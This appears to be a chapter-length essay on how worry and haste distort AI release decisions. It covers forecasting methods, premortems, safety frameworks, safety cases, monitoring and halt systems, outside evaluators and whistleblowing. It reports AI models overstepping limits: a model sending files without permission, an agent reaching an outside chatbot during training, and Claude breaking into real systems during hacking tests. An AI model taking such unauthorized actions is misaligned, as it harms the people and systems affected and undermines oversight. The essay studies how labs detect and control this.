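Groups can limit the spread of worry by collecting estimates before anyone speaks. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question anonymously and give their reasons. A coordinator shows everyone the answers, the experts answer again, and after a few rounds the coordinator usually takes the median. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of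 separate estimates in twelve comparisons and less accurate in two, so answering again after seeing the group's answers seems to improve accuracy. However, many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), people research the question and privately give a best estimate with a lower and an upper limit, then discuss their reasons and privately estimate again. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tried this with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the combined estimates generally beat those of individuals. Discussion helps when one person has misread the question or knows a fact the others don't. It also lets worry spread, but because the second estimate is private, someone who remains unconvinced doesn't have to argue about it.

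Neither method removes a worry that everyone brought into the room. Scored forecasts might, if reviewers make enough of them. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing a certain test. A reviewer who says 10% will average 0.09 on such questions, and one whose worry raises the answer to 30% will average 0.13. After a few dozen forecasts, the second reviewer can see that their estimates run too high.

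Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, and nearly all the improvement came after the first session. People may only have learned to adjust their estimates up or down, but that would be enough for a reviewer whose estimates are consistently too high. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to about an hour of training in probability. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained participants.

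All this depends on questions that soon have answers, such as what next week's test results will be.

### The premortem

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a short exercise for a team that has just heard a plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

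Because the exercise assumes the plan has failed, people can criticize it without seeming disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would run far too slowly on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who thought it might happen. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may have been bad. The paper therefore doesn't support the common claim that a premortem improves prediction by 30%, or Klein's description of it as showing that people correctly identify 30% more reasons for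 future outcomes.

Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010, with 178 students who evaluated a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem might make a team that already expects disaster even less accurate.

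An experiment by Gallop and colleagues is better evidence that premortems produce useful reasons. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced managers and engineers spent 45 minutes in small teams looking for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so a panel could compare the teams' lists with what had gone wrong. The panel, which didn't know which technique each team had used, found that premortem teams named more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the project. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a similar advantage among 111 auditors looking for signs of fraud.

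Finding risks helps little if nobody acts on them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,345 people, most of whom were predicting basketball results, fantasy football scores or their own progress toward a health goal. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Staff at an AI lab could similarly blame an imagined failure on reckless customers and rivals and overlook their own decisions, such as ending testing too early.

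Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants can exploit them to weaken a plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. To avoid leaks, they ran theirs quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. A lab that did the same would probably get franker answers, but it could not check later whether anyone had addressed the concerns raised.

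### Dissenters and audiences

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Real disagreement seems to work better still. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a member who sincerely disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with a member who had been told to disagree. People facing a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they knew they didn't have to persuade anyone.

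In a worried team, the real dissenter may be the person who thinks the model is safe. Saying so is awkward, because frightened colleagues may hear it as indifference to the danger. Collecting private estimates can show whether the team has such a person before the lab resorts to appointing someone to argue that side.

Reviewers may also reason better if they expect to explain themselves, but only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people become more self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment rather than the result. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it, and people who have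 already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

A reviewer who reports to an executive with a launch date to meet does not satisfy most of these conditions, and neither does a doctor who expects a lawsuit only if the patient dies. A knowledgeable colleague from another team who asks every reviewer to explain their reasoning, whatever they recommend, would come much closer to satisfying them.

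Accountability can weaken the effect of an emotion without removing the emotion. In 1998 Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Tetlock used a film to make people angry, then had them judge unrelated cases of negligence. Anger made participants more punitive, but much less so if they expected to explain their judgments. Those participants felt just as angry as the others. Fear may work differently, so repeating the experiment with fear would be useful.

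### A release meeting of eight worried people

Suppose eight worried reviewers meet to decide whether to replace a model already in use with a new one. As before, releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, so the lab should block any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. Before the meeting, the reviewers would put the new model's chance of being dangerous at 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 9 and 15%.

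In an open discussion, the reviewer who estimated 15% speaks first and describes how a different model once wiped a company's servers. If each of the others moves halfway toward 15%, the middle estimate becomes 10% and the lab blocks the model. If the reviewer who estimated 2% had spoken first with the same influence, the middle estimate would have been 3.5% and the lab would have released the model.

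| Procedure | Middle estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion, most worried reviewer first | 10% | Block |
| Open discussion, least worried reviewer first | 3.5% | Release |
| Private estimates, first round | 5% | Block, barely |
| Private estimates, second round | 6% | Block |

When estimates are private, speaking order doesn't matter. The written reasons also separate two pieces of evidence that the most worried reviewer had combined. The story about the servers concerns another model and is weak evidence about this one. But this reviewer has also read a transcript, which nobody else has seen, in which the new model tried to send a file outside the company without permission. After reading the reasons, the group estimates again, and the middle estimate rises slightly, to 6%, because of evidence about the model under review.

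The group then does a premortem on releasing the model. They imagine that it is six months later and the released model has done serious harm, and each person writes down how it happened. Several people write that the model leaked confidential files through a file-sharing tool that the testers never connected it to. The lab could test this in three days. The coordinator shouldn't collect new probability estimates at this point, because people who have just explained how an event happened tend to think it more likely.

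In the second premortem, the group assumes that the lab held the model back and the decision turned out badly. One person writes that customers stayed on the old model, which sends files without permission more often than the new one. Another writes that everyone was relieved by the delay but nobody used it for testing. Compared with blocking the model, releasing it might therefore be less dangerous than the group had assumed. If blocking a safe model is twice as bad as they thought, the limit rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, and a 6% chance of danger no longer justifies a block.

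With the three-day test, the eight don't need to agree on which limit is right. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, a failure raises the chance of danger from 6% to 22%, and a pass lowers it to 0.8%. Whichever result they get, the two limits lead to the same decision.

Nobody seems to have tested worried people with a pair of premortems, one imagining that a launch went wrong and the other that a delay did. In the closest experiment, with 53 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that imagining a plan's failure lowered confidence more than imagining its success did. This is some reason to think a single premortem would tilt a meeting. The second could tilt it too far the other way, since people who want to launch will easily think of reasons a delay went wrong. The lab should check those reasons as carefully as the reasons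 a launch went wrong.

### Whether calm hides danger

In an interview published by Rotman School of Management, Côté says that anxiety caused by thinking through the decision itself is useful information and may be a sign that caution is needed. He wants people to discount only incidental anxiety, which comes from something unrelated to the decision. He therefore accepts part of a possible objection, that teaching anxious reviewers to calm down would deprive a lab of warnings it needs.

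The objection therefore applies more strongly to some techniques than others. Asking people where a feeling comes from should leave integral anxiety intact if they answer correctly. Private estimates and accountability don't require anyone to feel calmer. Reappraisal and therapy could reduce both kinds of anxiety, and their effects on a good warning are harder to predict.

*Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment* found that participants who used reappraisal were less aroused, as measured by sweating and heart rate, while those who hid their feelings were more aroused. Among those who reappraised, arousal caused by the trading itself was also more closely tied to choosing the option with the best average payoff, especially after a loss. This is somewhat reassuring, because they seem to have made better use of their feelings even though they felt less.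 But people who tend to reappraise may differ from others in many ways, and traders get far quicker feedback than safety reviewers do.

Calm people have biases too. According to *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, most people are too optimistic about what will happen to them, and anxious people are less so. Garrett likewise found in experiments that people under threat took in bad news better. If a lab made its reviewers as calm as most people, it might replace their worry with ordinary overoptimism.

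The hardest case is a reviewer who feels uneasy about a transcript but can't say why, and who might wrongly blame a bad night's sleep if asked. A lab could mix the transcript with nine ordinary ones and ask a colleague who hasn't heard about it which of the ten is the most troubling. A colleague who was guessing would pick the same one only 10% of the time, so a match would justify a closer look at the model, though not a veto. If there is no match, the first reviewer may still have noticed something the second missed, so a lab with time to spare should ask a third.

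Labs could also test the objection by teaching one of these techniques to a random half of their reviewers, then having all the reviewers assess a mix of safe models and planted dangerous ones. If the trained reviewers caught fewer of the dangerous models than the others did, that would support the objection.

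## Rules, reporting and outside review in AI labs

Private estimates and premortems help only if somebody insists on using them, and a frightened or hurried team may skip them. A lab can make its decisions depend less on the team's mood by settling some questions in advance, bringing in outsiders and making it easier for staff to report bad news. The large labs have begun to do all three, mostly in 2026, and a few of these practices have already changed what a lab did or knew.

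### Thresholds set in advance

A safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangerous abilities in a model require which safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it promises safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

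The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and requires a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, and the company argues in periodic reports that the remaining risk is low.

People choose a threshold before they know which model will reach it, so neither fear of a particular model nor eagerness to sell it can affect the choice. In the tense weeks of August 2026, OpenAI's staff only had to find out whether Astra had critical hacking ability, because it was already settled that a model with that ability needed stronger safeguards.

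*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

If that figure had a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true speedup was above 2 would be about 44%, or somewhat less if, as Anthropic thought, its estimate was more likely too high than too low. A reviewer could correctly describe the estimate as "below 2" if relaxed or "about 2" if worried. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning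 threshold. A lab could avoid some of these arguments by announcing beforehand that it will treat any estimate within one standard error of the limit as over it.

Companies also change their own safety rules. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" safeguards to a model, it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

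Alarm can also lead a lab to tighten its safety requirements. In the August post that discussed Astra's possible "Critical" rating, OpenAI said it would revise its framework and that it now required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

It makes sense to revise some thresholds, because the first ones were largely guesses, but small increases can add up to a large one. The worried team in the first example blocked every model that scored above 0.5 and missed 1.6 of 10 dangerous ones. If a lab raised that threshold by 0.2 before each of five launches, it would end up at 1.5 and miss 5 of 10. One remedy would be to let a lab tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for models it has not begun to train. The lab would then sometimes be stuck for months with a threshold that everyone agrees is too strict.

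### Safety cases

To write a safety case, a lab's staff have to explain why they think a model is safe, which gives colleagues something more definite than a feeling to dispute. OpenAI aspires to write full safety cases but admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because unexpected behavior can emerge at each new level of capability.

Anthropic's August risk report is probably the closest public example. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of their behavior. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends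 on how independent the arguments are.

Suppose a lab starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, then makes three arguments that each halve the odds. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to 1.4%. If all three rest on the same tests, which the model may have recognized as tests, together they might halve the odds only once, leaving a 5.3% chance. That is above the 4.8% limit in the earlier examples, so the lab would have to block a model it would otherwise have released.

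A written safety case can also just confirm what its writers already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the document full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A team convinced that its model is dangerous could make the opposite mistake. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. This may catch slips, but it is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

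### Staged reviews and halt orders

OpenAI now requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's November overview, explains what changes at each step. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before that step, staff test how the model behaves and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past coding work.

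Reviewing a model in stages should reduce paralysis, since a worried reviewer can approve a limited trial without approving a release. It could also make a release harder to stop, because by the final review staff may have relied on the model for weeks and executives may have promised it to customers. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a lab can still refuse at a late stage, at least when it has better models on the way.

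The company has also built a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Researchers don't need to add a stop function to their own programs, and output also stops if the Control Room fails.

Staff have been much slower to stop problems than monitoring software has been to detect them. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the software detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It isn't clear whether the company's 30-minute rule covered this alert. If it did, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

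OpenAI's software now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. Removing human judgment makes sense here because the boundary is clear and a needless stop does little harm. An automatic rule would be a poor way to decide whether a model is too deceptive to release. Monitoring also takes a lot of extra computing, which OpenAI put in August at roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

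### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have no launch bonus at stake and are removed from the fear that can spread among a lab's staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 15, 2026. The three METR reviewers agreed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

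The "low risk" verdict rests on limited capability, which stops being reassuring as soon as models improve. The reason matters more than the verdict here because a team that heard only "low risk" might relax about the next model too.

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports METR's criticism that Anthropic's report called a kind of misbehavior unlikely when some real incidents had involved it. Unpublished examples also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring system for gaps by attacking it from end to end, and that it add the possibility of AI corrupting the company's safety decisions to its list of risks.

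Preparing for outside review has already helped one lab find a case it had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Staff found the fourth case without any criticism from METR, which fits the earlier research on accountability.

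Outside review is slow, though. METR's report on the risk as of July came out in late October. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviewed an earlier report on chemical and biological risks, received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 further questions over two months. A lab that waited this long before every release would release far fewer models, which some of its staff would welcome.

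### Who controls what outsiders publish

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of how the models are built. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

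| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
| METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive private data | Could redact any private information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Nearly what its own risk assessors see | No veto; can require redactions of agreed kinds and decides what qualifies |
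| Assessors inside OpenAI | Only what the agreed project covers | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In November, redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could state their main conclusions freely. They also published a list of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

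Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full text of METR's report. In its letter of December 4, the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but a confidential copy would largely deal with it. Until someone else can check the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

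OpenAI has been more cautious about access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR and three other organizations that study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

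Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but OpenAI's pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of credible partners but agreed that the company had not kept the promise. By December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its project so much that it might not reach a firm finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The public knows this because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work, which may prove more useful than access to a few more documents.

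Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees, and it shares a building with some of those employees.

METR's staff have no launch to protect, but many of them probably share the lab employees' fears, and some recently left the labs. Outside review by METR may therefore correct for commercial pressure much better than for alarm shared across the field. A lab worried about this could add a reviewer known to be skeptical of catastrophic risk. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, points out that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Evaluators who run the same automated test should get much the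 same result whether they are frightened or calm.

### Speaking up

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, studied eight hospital nursing units and expected the better teams to make fewer medication errors. Instead, the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. An interviewer who did not know the error rates also found that people in those units talked more openly about mistakes.

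Eight units is a tiny sample, but counting reports can mislead in any organization. A team that makes 10 mistakes and reports 8 appears to make twice as many as a team that makes 20 and reports 4. A lab that praises the testing team that raises the fewest concerns may be rewarding it for not reporting problems.

In 1999 Edmondson published a study of psychological safety in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety means that team members feel safe taking risks with one another, such as admitting an error or asking for help. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, and this learning was associated with better performance. People can feel this safety and still fear the product, as when a tester is terrified of a model but comfortable telling the director so.

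At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with Californian and European law, adds a formal process through which employees can escalate incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These proposals and reports still go mostly to the company's leaders. Several lab employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who believe that may not think a report is worth the trouble.

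Staff who report safety concerns now have some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may fall outside it. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

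These laws help someone who has a document showing that the company broke a rule. They are less useful to a tester who feels uneasy about a transcript but can't yet identify a specific danger. A manager who responds well to vague concerns probably helps that tester more than a statute does. The labs don't seem to publish how many concerns their reporting channels receive or how those concerns are handled, so outsiders can't tell whether people use the channels.

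### Publishing incidents

Rumors about a dangerous model probably frighten people more than they inform them, particularly when each team has heard a different version. A published account at least lets reviewers argue about the same facts. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and reports them publicly where it considers disclosure possible and appropriate.

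A worried reviewer and a relaxed one could still each find figures to support their view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's own search of 481 million transcripts had found four break-ins.

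Neither figure measures how likely the model is to misbehave in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and was testing without the usual safeguards. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything. Incident reports would be more useful if they always stated how often a model misbehaved and how many real opportunities it had to do so.

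Having accounts from both the company and an outsider also helps, because readers can examine the points where the two descriptions of an incident differ. The institute published its own report in August, and Anthropic released its later analysis alongside an independent one.

### Tired testers

Lack of sleep may explain some of what looks like worry in a testing team. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported a trial in which junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. An AI lab that tests a model around the clock before a launch should expect a similar rise in errors.

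Shorter hours don't always reduce errors. In a larger trial that Landrigan's group published in 2020, doctors in children's intensive care made more errors on the schedule without very long shifts. Each doctor also had more patients on that schedule, which appeared to explain much of the increase. If a lab shortens its testers' hours but keeps the launch date and hires nobody, each tester will have to read more transcripts per hour.

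Older research supports rotating staff between tasks. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Staff who check monitoring alerts do similar work, so a lab could move them to another task several times a day. It could also keep anyone who has just worked through a testing rush from casting the deciding vote on release. Counseling and therapy are worth offering mainly for the staff's own sake.

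The labs don't appear to publish how many hours their testers work before a launch. They could easily compare those hours with the number of problems found only after release.

### Matching practices to distortions

No lab seems to have compared its decisions with and without any of these practices. The table shows what has happened so far.

| Distortion | Practices most likely to help | Record in AI labs |
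|---|---|---|
| Inflated risk estimates | Safety cases that outsiders check, incident reports that count opportunities | METR found weak steps in Anthropic's case, but nobody has measured whether estimates improved |
| One-sided search | Outside review | Preparing for it uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed |
| Haste | Fixed thresholds, staged reviews, rested testers | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at a late stage; no published evidence on rest |
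| Paralysis | Time limits and automatic halts | Staff took hours to stop a run in September; automatic halts have little public record |
| Silence | Psychological safety, anonymous channels, legal protection | Studied in hospitals and factories, but apparently not in labs |

The halting rule would be the easiest to test. A lab could stage fake escapes at random times, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long the staff take to pause the run. If they pause it sooner in the week after a frightening incident, or later in the week before a launch, their decisions still depend on mood.
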